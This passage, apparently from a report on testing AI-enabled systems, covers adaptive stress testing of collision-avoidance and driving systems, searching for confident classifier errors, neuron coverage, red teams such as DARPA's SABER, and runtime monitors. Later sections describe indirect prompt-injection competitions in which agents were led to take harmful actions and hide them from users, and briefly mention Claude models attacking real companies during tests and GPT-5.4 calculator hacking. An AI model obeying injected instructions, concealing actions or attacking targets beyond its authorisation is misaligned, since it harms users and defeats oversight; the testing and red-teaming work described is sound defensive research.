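Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X was being developed to replace the existing system, TCAS, and the US Federal Aviation Administration supplied both as sealed programs. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The algorithm searched over manoeuvres that pilots might make when not following an instruction.

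| Search | Starting situations | Near collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | In 18 of the 100 situations |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | In 25 of the 100 situations |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28 runs, from 10 situations |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39 runs, from 22 situations |

Ordinary random simulation (Monte Carlo sampling) found no near collisions when Lee and colleagues gave it the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters.

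Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a near-collision, and the algorithm then searched for ways to cause one, so the 18 per cent is not an estimate of risk. In a separate set of about 75 million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of about 3.6 in 10,000, compared with 4.4 for TCAS.

The details of the failures were more informative than their number. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to react to the first instruction. A pilot told to climb was by then below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. Many other failures required unlikely manoeuvres, such as a sudden dive towards an aircraft about to pass safely below. In some three-aircraft encounters, ACAS X instructed all three to climb at the same rate, so they came closer horizontally without gaining any vertical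 separation. The development team already knew of this fault, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it. The search had therefore found a real design problem without using the program's internal logic.

The last two rows of the table come from a variant in which the algorithm drives two simulators at once and receives the highest reward when one system fails and the other does not. Testers can also use this variant to look for regressions in a retrained model by comparing it with its predecessor.

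### Later applications

Other researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight-path prediction, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020). *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) reports that it has also been applied to electric ferries and planners based on language models. Much of the work on road vehicles used simple academic driving programs, which are easy to make fail. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) instead worked with engineers from Torc Robotics to test the company's commercial planner for self-driving trucks.

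In one test scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of a truck while a testing algorithm adds errors to the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. With random errors, a standard academic driving model crashed in 40.1 per cent of runs, while a commercial planner did not crash in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing produced a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 further runs. The cloud computing cost about two cents per collision.

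However, these collisions nearly all followed one pattern. Once the algorithm had found an error that caused a collision, it tended to reuse it rather than search for others, so several hundred collisions may come from a single weakness. Warner and colleagues compared it with a second method, which generates many sequences of errors, keeps the 30 per cent that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model on those and repeats the process. This method produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and, under the assumed error model, far more likely. The truck could not physically have braked in time in four of the nine. Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner, so its engineers can act on those.

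Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained an algorithm to use several simulated ships to provoke a collision with a vessel under automatic control. Their simulator combines models from different suppliers, and the models' internal state may be hidden, so the algorithm keeps a memory of what it has observed. The reward also discourages abrupt changes of course, because testers would learn little about ordinary traffic from a collision with a ship that swerved to ram the vessel. The trained algorithm worked across different encounters, and the team could adapt it to another version of the collision-avoidance system. Testers of a system whose software changes often would therefore not have to start each search from scratch.

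### Finding confident errors

When a classifier reports low confidence, an operator can check its answer, but a confident error gives no such warning. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. The model may learn to separate the animals by colour alone and then confidently call a white dog a cat.

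People can find such errors by labelling the model's confident predictions, but they can't label them all. Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted to find as many errors as possible with a fixed number of labels. Their method, which does not need access to the model's internals or its training data, has these steps:

1. Collect the inputs that the model has placed in one important class with confidence above a threshold, 0.65 in their experiments.
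2. Divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and give each group a short description.
3. Have a person label one random item from each group.
4. Calculate a score for every group, have the person label a random item from the group with the highest score, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

The fourth step is a multi-armed bandit algorithm, named after a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play. The score of group i is:

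score(i) = u(i) + √(2 log N / n(i))

Here u(i) is the average return from group i so far. A label's return is 1 if it reveals an error and 0 if not, minus a small penalty for the person's effort. The number of labels in group i is n(i), and N is the total for all groups. The square root is large for groups that the person has hardly examined, so the algorithm occasionally selects them again even if their first few items were correct. Lakkaraju and colleagues also give older labels less weight in the averages and counts, because every error found leaves one fewer in its group.

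They tested the method on four datasets:

| Dataset | Size | Source of the confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about films, positive or negative | 10,000 | Some kinds of negative sentence removed from training |
| Sentences about films, subjective or objective | 10,000 | Some kinds of sentence removed from training |
| Amazon reviews | 50,000 | Trained on electronics, tested on books |
| Pictures of cats and dogs | 25,000 | Trained only on black dogs and on cats that were not black |

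The person could label a fifth of the confident predictions. The errors were more concentrated in the method's groups than in random groups of the same size. Entropy, which measures how evenly the errors are spread, was 32 to 37 per cent lower. The algorithm chose between those groups better than the alternatives on three datasets, but a standard bandit algorithm did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. On the pictures, the full method outperformed random labelling and labelling the least confident predictions first. It used most of its labels on white and brown dogs and soon selected few white cats, which the model had seen in training.

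These were small tasks even at the time, and the main results are for decision trees, which are much simpler than modern neural networks. The method's scores matter less today than its two assumptions, which are that errors occur in clusters and that the recorded features can distinguish those clusters from other inputs. If the drone misses trucks with hot engines, and nobody has recorded engine temperature or anything related to it, the algorithm can do no better than a blind search.

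Later work reduced the need for labelling or made the groups easier to understand. *Model Rectification via Unknown Unknowns Extraction from Deployment Samples* (Abrahao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that adds a sample of data from actual use to the training set and looks for unfamiliar kinds of input without asking a person to label chosen items. IBM Research's *Managing the risk in AI* presents FreaAI, a tool that searches for groups with high error rates and describes them in ordinary terms. In IBM's example, the tool might show a bank that its loan model makes too many mistakes about people aged 45 to 60 on the US East Coast.

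### Proposing and naming groups of failures

Images have no columns for attributes such as age or address, so groups of images are harder to describe. A model trained on both pictures and text can sort the misclassified images by content, and a language model can then propose a name for each group, such as "trucks seen from directly above on snow". The name is a hypothesis about what causes the errors. To check it, testers collect new images that fit the description and similar images that don't, then compare the error rates. If the rates are equal, the images shared the named feature, but it did not cause the errors.

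For language models, a program can also write the test questions. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a tree search in which every node holds a question, its verified answer, the tested model's reply and whether that reply was wrong. The program chooses between two ways of proposing the next question, called Macro and Micro, and gives more effort to areas that produce repeated failures but remain little explored. The bandit algorithm makes much the same compromise, but Lakkaraju and colleagues could search only a fixed collection of inputs. Without verified answers, the program would also collect cases in which the tested model was right and the question-writer was wrong.

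There is some evidence that groups of similar errors have a common cause. For *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), researchers sorted the errors of two image classifiers into groups and retrained each classifier on its original training data plus 85 per cent of the images in one group. On average, the retrained classifiers correctly classified 67 and 69 per cent of the remaining images in that group, but only 28 and 30 per cent of the images in other groups. They had previously misclassified all of these images. Since retraining on one group also corrected some errors in others, the boundaries between groups are evidently not sharp.

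### Whether neuron coverage predicts faults

Because a test can run all of a neural network's code and still reveal little, Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead:

neuron coverage = (neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold) / (all neurons)

In most of the systems tested, a single random input ran 100 per cent of the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. Researchers have since proposed many refinements to neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates, and several testing tools try to raise this score. A high score would be useful to a test manager if it meant that few faults remained, or at least that the tests were good at finding them.

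The evidence that test sets with higher coverage find more faults is poor. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* reports how coverage correlated with the number of faults found by random sets of test images. For four of the networks, the original neuron-coverage score had a statistically significant correlation in two of 20 comparisons, when one would be expected by chance. A simpler measure of how much the images differed from one another, which needs no access to the network, did better, but its correlations of 0.25 to 0.39 are still too weak for it to serve as a pass mark.

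*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, cites a study that found no significant correlation between this family of scores and errors on natural inputs. High-coverage tests had found faults largely because the tools generated the tests in much the same way as attacks. The survey is more favourable to "surprise coverage", which compares a network's response to a test input with its responses to training data, but the 2021 experiments found no significant correlation for surprise coverage in one of the image classifiers. Raising coverage does not reliably improve the network either. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, found that examples that raised coverage improved a model no more than examples that left coverage unchanged.

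Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower a leading newer coverage score, which is based on how widely neuron outputs vary. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set includes both original tests. The score's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42 per cent in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Kim and colleagues also object to judging coverage by the faults it finds, because a set of only extreme cases may find many faults while leaving most ordinary conditions untested. On that view, coverage may still help testers vary their inputs, but a high score is no reason to stop testing.

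### How many simulated failures recur in the real world

A system that crashes in simulation may not fail the same way in the real vehicle, because the simulator is inaccurate or because the disturbances that caused the crash never occur. Warner and colleagues did not investigate this gap. They set the sensor errors at the maximum that a safety specification would allow, without measuring a real sensor, so a good sensor might never produce some of the errors that caused the simulated collisions. Lee and colleagues noted that their simulator omitted the early traffic warnings that pilots receive, which made sudden dangerous manoeuvres look more likely than they are. The developers already knew about the three-aircraft fault, which provided some outside confirmation of that finding, but this does not establish how often simulated failures in general also happen in real operation.

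A test team can estimate how often its own simulator's failures recur in physical tests by repeating a random sample of them on a closed track or range, with soft dummy vehicles if necessary. If eight of 20 recur, the estimate is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 19 to 64 per cent. The sample should include different kinds of failure, because 20 copies of the same crash would mostly measure how well the simulator reproduces that crash.

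The team also needs to repeat some runs that the system passed in simulation, because a simulator can miss real failures as well as produce false ones. For example, OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations predicted only about a twentieth of the calculator hacking that later occurred with GPT-5.4. Missed failures are probably a more serious problem for a search than false alarms, because engineers examine false alarms and can discard them, but nobody examines runs that appear to have gone well.

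### Why a search cannot leave its parameters

A search can only combine the disturbances its designers gave it, however long it runs. In the ACAS X study, the sensors had no noise and pilots always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay, so the search could not have discovered a failure caused by a faulty altimeter or a pilot who ignored the warning. In the truck study, the search could shift the apparent position of the nearest vehicle but could not make the vehicle disappear from the truck's view.

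Pei and colleagues mention a real accident in which a Google self-driving car hit a bus because it wrongly predicted that the bus would give way. This collision could not happen in a simulator where buses always give way.

Designers can add parameters, which sometimes helps a great deal. *Dynasto* (2026) cites earlier work in which varying a scenario's initial conditions was decisive for finding further failures, and its own method searches over both initial conditions and the behaviour of another vehicle. But each added parameter enlarges the search space, and someone still has to think of adding it.

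The assumed probabilities also limit the search. Lee and colleagues treat disturbances at different moments as independent. If a camera has a 1 in 100 chance of placing a vehicle too far to the left at any given step, ten such errors in a row would have a probability of 1 in 10^20 under this assumption, and the algorithm would favour failures with higher probabilities. But one knock to the camera's bracket could cause all ten errors. A search for the "most likely" failure can therefore miss a common one if the model of the disturbances leaves out its cause.

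### What unscripted field trials add

In an unscripted field trial, testers give a crew the real system and a mission but let them choose their route, their timing and how they use the equipment. The crew deal with whatever weather and traffic they meet. Testers do not have to list the conditions in advance, so the trial can include some that no simulator contains.

Users create many of the conditions that cause failure. An operator who doubts a label on the drone's screen might zoom in and out several times to get a better look. If the classifier was trained only on steady video, its labels may start to flicker, which makes the operator zoom even more. A simulator with a fixed zoom would never produce this failure, and an engineer who knows how the system works might never use it that way.

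One such incident can add a new parameter to the search. The testers first use the logs to reproduce it, then add the speed and range of the zoom to the simulator and run the search algorithm to find the combinations that cause the most trouble. They may find that slow zooming is harmless by day but makes the system lose vehicles at dusk. They can then fly a few tests with an ordinary crew to check whether the result holds outside the simulator.

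Field trials are slow, and crews who have trained together may all use the equipment in the same way. Sending crews from different units at different times of year is likely to reveal more than giving the same crew extra flying hours.

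## Using red teams to find new attacks

Human opponents can try things that the designers of a search algorithm never considered. A red team is a group authorised to act as the opponent during a test. Under NIST's definition, given in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the team's purpose is to improve security by showing what successful attacks do and what works for the defenders. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, set up a programme called SABER to build a model red team for AI-enabled battlefield systems.

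### Agreeing on aims and limits

The red team, the system's owners and the test director first need to agree on what would count as a successful attack. "The classifier makes a mistake" is a poor definition for the drone that picks out vehicles on the ground, because the classifier makes mistakes even when no one is attacking it. "The operator reports an empty road when three trucks are on it" is better, and testers can check it against the trucks' recorded positions. *GreyZone* (2026) points out that evaluating a commercial service that automatically attacks software agents also requires stating explicitly what counts as success and what evidence supports that judgment.

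The limits on a red team should state which people, equipment and networks it may target, which radio frequencies it may jam, and who can stop the exercise. A red team that includes AI agents needs these limits at least as much, because Claude models attacked real companies during tests.

Some rules keep the test focused on the learned component. SABER allows the team to break into a vehicle's computer and alter the model so that the vehicle steers badly, but not to take over the steering directly. That limit is reasonable for a research programme on AI, but a real opponent would use whichever route was easier. In an operational test, a conventional cybersecurity team therefore has to cover whatever the AI red team's rules exclude.

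### Choosing the starting access

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists four levels of access. Testers do not always use the terms in the same way, but they usually mean roughly this:

| Level | What the team starts with | What a success shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's parameters and code | The weakness exists, but an outsider may be unable to exploit it | Fairly good evidence against the kinds of attack tried |
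| Grey-box | Some inside knowledge, such as the type of model | What an insider or a supplier's employee could do | Little about an opponent who knows more |
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Repeated queries are enough to find the weakness | Perhaps only that the team made too few queries |
| Hidden-box | Only what an outsider can observe | A real opponent could probably do the same | Very little, because a real opponent may have much longer |

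Giving a red team generous access can partly make up for its lack of time. The team may have a week on the range, while a hostile state may have spent two years buying similar equipment, recruiting an engineer and practising on a copy. If testers give the team the model's parameters on the first day, they can find out what such an opponent could do after that preparation, but not how hard the parameters would have been to get.

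A programme that can run several rounds should therefore vary the red team's access to the system and record the lowest level of access at which each attack worked. An attack that works from the roadside is more urgent than one that needs the model's parameters, which may be tolerable if the parameters are well protected.

### Examining the system cooperatively, then attacking it as an outsider

The US military tests ordinary cybersecurity in six phases, ending with a cooperative assessment followed by an adversarial one (Bastian, 2025). In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian, an Army officer who manages SABER, argued that AI security had no equivalent and proposed copying the sequence.

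In the cooperative phase, the system's engineers help the red team by explaining how data moves from the sensors to the operator, answering questions about the map of the attack surface, and running inputs that the team finds suspicious. This can quickly reveal weaknesses that would take an outsider months to find. In the adversarial phase, the engineers stop helping and the defenders behave as they would in service. The team has to get its own access, deliver the attack and, if the test requires stealth, avoid being noticed.

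The problem with this order is that people who have spent two weeks reading the design cannot forget it when they start playing an outsider. Testers can bring in new people for the second phase, or they can keep the same team and require it to show how an outsider could have learned what each step requires. The second option is cheaper but depends on the team being honest about what it would have guessed without seeing the design.

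### Recording the effect on the mission

An attack can lower a model's accuracy without making the mission fail. Suppose an attack hides a truck from the drone's classifier in 70 per cent of video frames. If the truck is in view for 200 frames and the operator needs only a few good ones, the operator will still find it. Another attack might lower accuracy over the whole flight by only one percentage point but make the mission fail by hiding the one vehicle the crew were sent to find.

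In SABER, DARPA counts an attack's effect on the system and on the decisions of the person supervising it. It also accepts attacks in which the model's output remains correct but causes trouble in the software that receives it, if this produces the intended operational effect. A tester who measured only the classifier's accuracy would miss these attacks.

For every attempt, the log should also record the red team's starting access, the time and money spent, whether the defenders noticed, and whether the attack worked a second time.

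### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA's SABER program is probably the most fully documented plan for red-teaming AI under operational conditions. In the call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA justifies the program by arguing, like the National Academies committee, that most research gives attackers unrealistic access. It regards the results of that research as an upper bound on what would work in practice. A printed pattern that fools a classifier in the laboratory may fail outdoors, where the viewing angle, light and weather keep changing.

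DARPA planned two exercises over 24 months:

| | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous rotary-wing drone |
| Task | Drive across terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Red team's aim | Lower the average speed | Lower the mission success rate |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal, satellite navigation, lidar, radar | Cameras and possibly thermal |
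| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. In the other three, it uses tools contractors developed for the programme. The gaps between experiments let the team learn from one attempt before the next, as a real opponent would.

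Under the call, the team gets no access in advance, such as passwords, model parameters or a planted backdoor. The FAQ, published later the same month, says the organisers will vary how much information they provide so they can compare the four access levels. The two documents conflict slightly, but they can both be right if the team normally has to gain access itself and the organisers sometimes tell it more.

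The team may combine physical, digital, cyber and electronic attacks. Physical attacks change the scene, digital ones exploit the way the model processes its input, cyber ones reach computers and data stores, and electronic ones interfere with sensors or radio links. One kind of attack can supply what another lacks. For example, a team that steals the model's parameters through a computer network can use them to design a better physical disguise. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and neglected the rest of the pipeline.

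The plan does not include strengthening the systems, although the red team will share what it learns with their owners. It covers only discriminative AI, which interprets data, and excludes generative models. The government team that designs the exercises also carries out and evaluates the attacks, and the programme's main score measures that team. An outside scorer would remove this conflict of interest.

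DARPA expected to start SABER in November 2025 but was still awarding contracts well into 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract in May to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the program's 24 months began with the February award, the first exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026, so SABER's design is useful, but the program does not yet provide evidence of how vulnerable these systems are.

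### Working out SABER's effectiveness score

DARPA scores the red team with a formula that rewards damage, speed and low cost:

R = 1 / (wP × P + wT × T + wC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower P means a more damaging attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights wP, wT and wC add up to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters in the setting.

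Suppose an attack slows the ground vehicle from 5 metres per second to 2, so that P = 2/5 = 0.4. If T = 0.5, C = 0.3 and the weights are equal, the weighted sum is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.4, and R = 1/0.4 = 2.5. DARPA wants R to exceed the baseline by 10 per cent in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth. For a baseline of 2.5, those targets are 2.75, 3.0 and 3.5.

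The team can reach 3.5 in very different ways. With time and cost unchanged, it would have to slow the vehicle to about 0.3 metres per second, nearly a standstill. It could also leave the vehicle at 2 metres per second and cut T and C from a combined 0.8 to 0.46. Faster and cheaper attacks are a danger, but a reader who sees only a 40 per cent rise in R may assume that the attacks became more damaging. P, T and C should therefore appear alongside R.

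Equal weights can also rank doing nothing above a real attack. Doing nothing has P = 1 and T = C = 0, so R = 3, which is higher than the score of the attack that cut the vehicle's speed by more than half. A quick, cheap attack with hardly any effect would score almost as well. If wP is 0.8 and the other two weights are 0.1 each, the attack that slowed the vehicle still scores 2.5, but doing nothing scores only 1.25.

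In Bastian's slides, 1/R falls as attacks become more damaging, faster or cheaper, so it is closer to a measure of security, although the slides call it a proxy for security risk.

A more serious problem is that, for the drone, the slides divide the mission failure rate under attack by the normal mission success rate. P therefore rises as the attack gets worse for the drone, and can exceed 1. The call for proposals describes the aim as reducing the success rate, which suggests dividing the success rate under attack by the normal success rate instead. The table compares the two versions for a drone that normally completes 90 per cent of its missions, with T, C and the equal weights as before.

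| Success rate under attack | P and R as on the slides | P and R as restated |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | P = 0.78, R = 1.90 | P = 0.33, R = 2.65 |
| 0% | P = 1.11, R = 1.57 | P = 0, R = 3.75 |

On the slides' version, a red team would lower its score by defeating the drone completely.

Even the restated score will be imprecise, because a week allows few missions. If the drone completes six of 20 missions under attack, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is roughly 12 to 54 per cent. R could then be anywhere from about 2.1 to 3.2, even if everything else in the formula were known exactly. Testers could not distinguish a 10 per cent improvement between two experiments from chance.

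### The Marines and the cardboard box

The best-known case of people improvising to defeat a military AI system comes from an earlier DARPA programme, Squad X, which was developing a sensor to detect people approaching a squad. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, tells the story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), based on an account by Phil Root of DARPA. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, Root challenged them to reach and touch it without being detected.

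Eight Marines tried to approach the system undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and Root could hear them giggling all the way. Another stripped a fir tree and approached hidden behind it. The system had learned to recognise people walking, and none of these Marines looked like a person walking.

The Marines had no access to the model, but they presumably knew what data it was trained on, because they had supplied it. That knowledge may have helped them more than access to the parameters would have. Their methods took a day to work out and cost almost nothing. A simulator that varied only the Marines' speed, clothing and distance would not have produced their somersaults.

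This anecdote describes one small trial of an early system, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that it does not indicate what AI could do in 2023. A detector trained on more varied data might well notice a moving box. The trial is better evidence of what opponents can do than of what detectors can do. Ordinary users of the equipment found several unlisted threats in a day when they had a clear goal, the freedom to choose their own methods and a reason to care about winning.

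### Competitions to attack language-model agents

Organisers of public competitions give the same freedom to many more people, though only through a computer. The security company Gray Swan has run two large competitions on language-model agents. Many of the attacks were indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

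*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long competition in March and April 2025, in which participants could attack an agent indirectly or by talking to it directly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition limited to indirect attacks. In most of its scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user a final answer that did not reveal it.

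| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |

Participants broke every model in both competitions. The 2025 report's headline rate of 12.7 per cent is the share of user sessions that ended in a successful attack, and one session could contain many attempts. Comparing it with the 3.2 per cent from 2026 would wrongly suggest a large improvement. In 2025, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7 per cent.

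In the 2026 competition, the success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. Even at 0.5 per cent, an attacker would have about a 50 per cent chance of at least one success after 139 attempts, if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. However, the participants had more access than most real attackers would, because they saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over a longer exchange.

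Attacks that beat a well-defended model often worked on weaker ones too. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models. None of the attacks selected from successes against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A team short of time may therefore learn more by attacking the most resistant version available, and an opponent who breaks that version could probably use the same attack on several other products.

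The number of successful attacks is a poor guide to the number of weaknesses. One participant produced 63 attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They differed by only a few words, so the organisers' removal of exact duplicates didn't catch them. Zorz (2026) gives a similar warning about large collections of attacks in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Test managers should group attacks that depend on the same idea and report the number of groups.

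*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that CAISI took part in the competition because models have become resistant to the known attacks in fixed benchmarks, while real opponents keep looking for new ones. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes.

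### Human and automated red teams

Companies increasingly use language models to attack other language models. OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red by self-play, in which it learns to break defending models while they learn to resist it. Like a human red-teamer, it can test versions of an attack on the defender before submitting one. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacker succeeded more often than the general-purpose GPT-5.5 with the same number of trials. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human red-teamers.

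Other evidence favours automation on tasks of this kind. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites an analysis of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time and manual ones 47.6 per cent. The gap may partly reflect who chose to automate, since people who can write automated attacks are probably better attackers anyway.

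Automated attackers improve quickly with feedback. In one set of customer-management tasks, the attacker in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) succeeded about 37 per cent of the time on its first attempt, over 85 per cent of the time within three rounds of revision, and nearly always after ten. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) had the agent under attack diagnose why each attempt failed, while a separate model wrote the next one. This method had a success rate of 63.2 per cent across four kinds of work. But the diagnosis used the agent's observations and, where available, its reasoning, and success fell by 6 to 17 per cent when the reasoning was removed. An outsider would not normally see either, so the result belongs nearer the white-box end of the scale.

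Human red teams cost more. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts spent 144 hours writing 2,894 attack strategies for about $20,000. Of these, 386 worked against at least one model, at roughly $52 per success. The researchers then pooled the human and automated attacks and replayed them all against every model. This is a sensible way to use both kinds of red team, because each may break systems that the other cannot.

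Comparing the success rates of human and automated attacks can mislead. A machine that makes 1,000 attempts per scenario will break more scenarios than a person who makes ten, even if the person's attempts are better. The rules may also differ. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested attacks aimed at particular defences, human competitors had to make the agent complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while automated attacks had to make it complete only the attacker's. A fair comparison would give both sides the same access, budget and definition of success.

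People also still had an advantage on some difficult tasks in 2026. Pogorelec's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that in hacking contests on the Hack The Box training platform, teams that used AI were faster, but the best human team solved more challenges. According to gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, OpenAI still needed people for attacks that use images or unfold over several turns.

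In nearly all of these comparisons, the organisers had already decided where the attack would enter. Human and automated attackers typed into the same text field, and neither could choose to jam the radio, mislead the operator or hide under a cardboard box. For a physical system, it therefore makes sense for the human team to look for new ways in and for automated attackers to try variations on what the team finds. If the Marines' cardboard box works once, a program can vary the box's size, distance and lighting, and repeat all the tests whenever the developer retrains the detector.

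## Detecting something new while the test is running

A red team or an unscripted flight can cause a failure that nobody planned, but testers learn little from it if they don't notice it. They may find it later in the logs. A runtime monitor, which is a separate check on the system as it runs, can alert them in time to try again with the same crew, weather and opponent. In service, the same alarm might also trigger an automatic fallback.

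### What a monitor can watch

On the vehicle-spotting drone, testers could place monitors at several points:

| What the monitor watches | Possible sign of trouble | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions, through other sensors | The drone is above its permitted height | An unfamiliar vehicle on an ordinary day |
| Input images | Unusual brightness, blur or noise | A strange object in a normal-looking picture |
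| The model's internal activity | Activity unlike that during correct detections | A new vehicle that the model represents like a familiar one |
| Confidence | A low score for every class | A confident error |
| Outputs | A truck that vanishes between two frames | A steady, plausible error |
| Physical behaviour | A sudden dive or a departure from the search area | A wrong label that does not affect the flight |

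The National Academies describe "watchdog" monitors that compare a system's output with limits set in advance and take control if the system goes outside them. For a software agent, that output includes tool calls. An attack that keeps the output within the limits will not set off the monitor.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined three monitors on a model that locates the runway in images taken during landing. The first checked the aircraft's position and angle against an agreed approach path. The second flagged images with extreme brightness, colour saturation, edge content or entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are). The third flagged internal activity in the model that fell outside the ranges recorded during correct detections. The model made errors on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic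 test images. The table gives each result as a share of all the images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal activity | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The monitors caught mostly different errors, so together they caught about half. But the model had correctly handled about three of every four images they rejected.

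The researchers then degraded the images. Under the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6 per cent of them. The image-property monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. The internal-activity monitor, which had looked the most efficient on ordinary images, caught about one error in 17. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems. A test team can tolerate more false alarms, because each one takes up a reviewer's time but does not interrupt a landing.

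Programmes need to plan for monitors early. At a 2022 workshop, Defense Department tester Chad Bieber warned that testers cannot always check the inputs and outputs of an AI component inside larger software, and that adding instruments afterwards might change how the software runs (National Academies, *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions*, 2023). A checklist in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) includes logging and performance monitoring among the requirements a programme should write at the start.

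### How detectors score an unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input looks and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Most detectors compute the score from either the confidence or the internal features of a classifier already trained for its ordinary task.

A classifier first calculates a number z for each class, then converts these numbers into probabilities:

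probability of class c = e^z(c) / (sum of e^z over all classes)

If the drone's classifier scores an image 5 for truck, 2 for car and 1 for tank, the probability of truck is 94 per cent. If the scores are 2, 1.5 and 1, the highest probability is only 51 per cent. The simplest detectors treat an image as possibly new when its highest probability is low.

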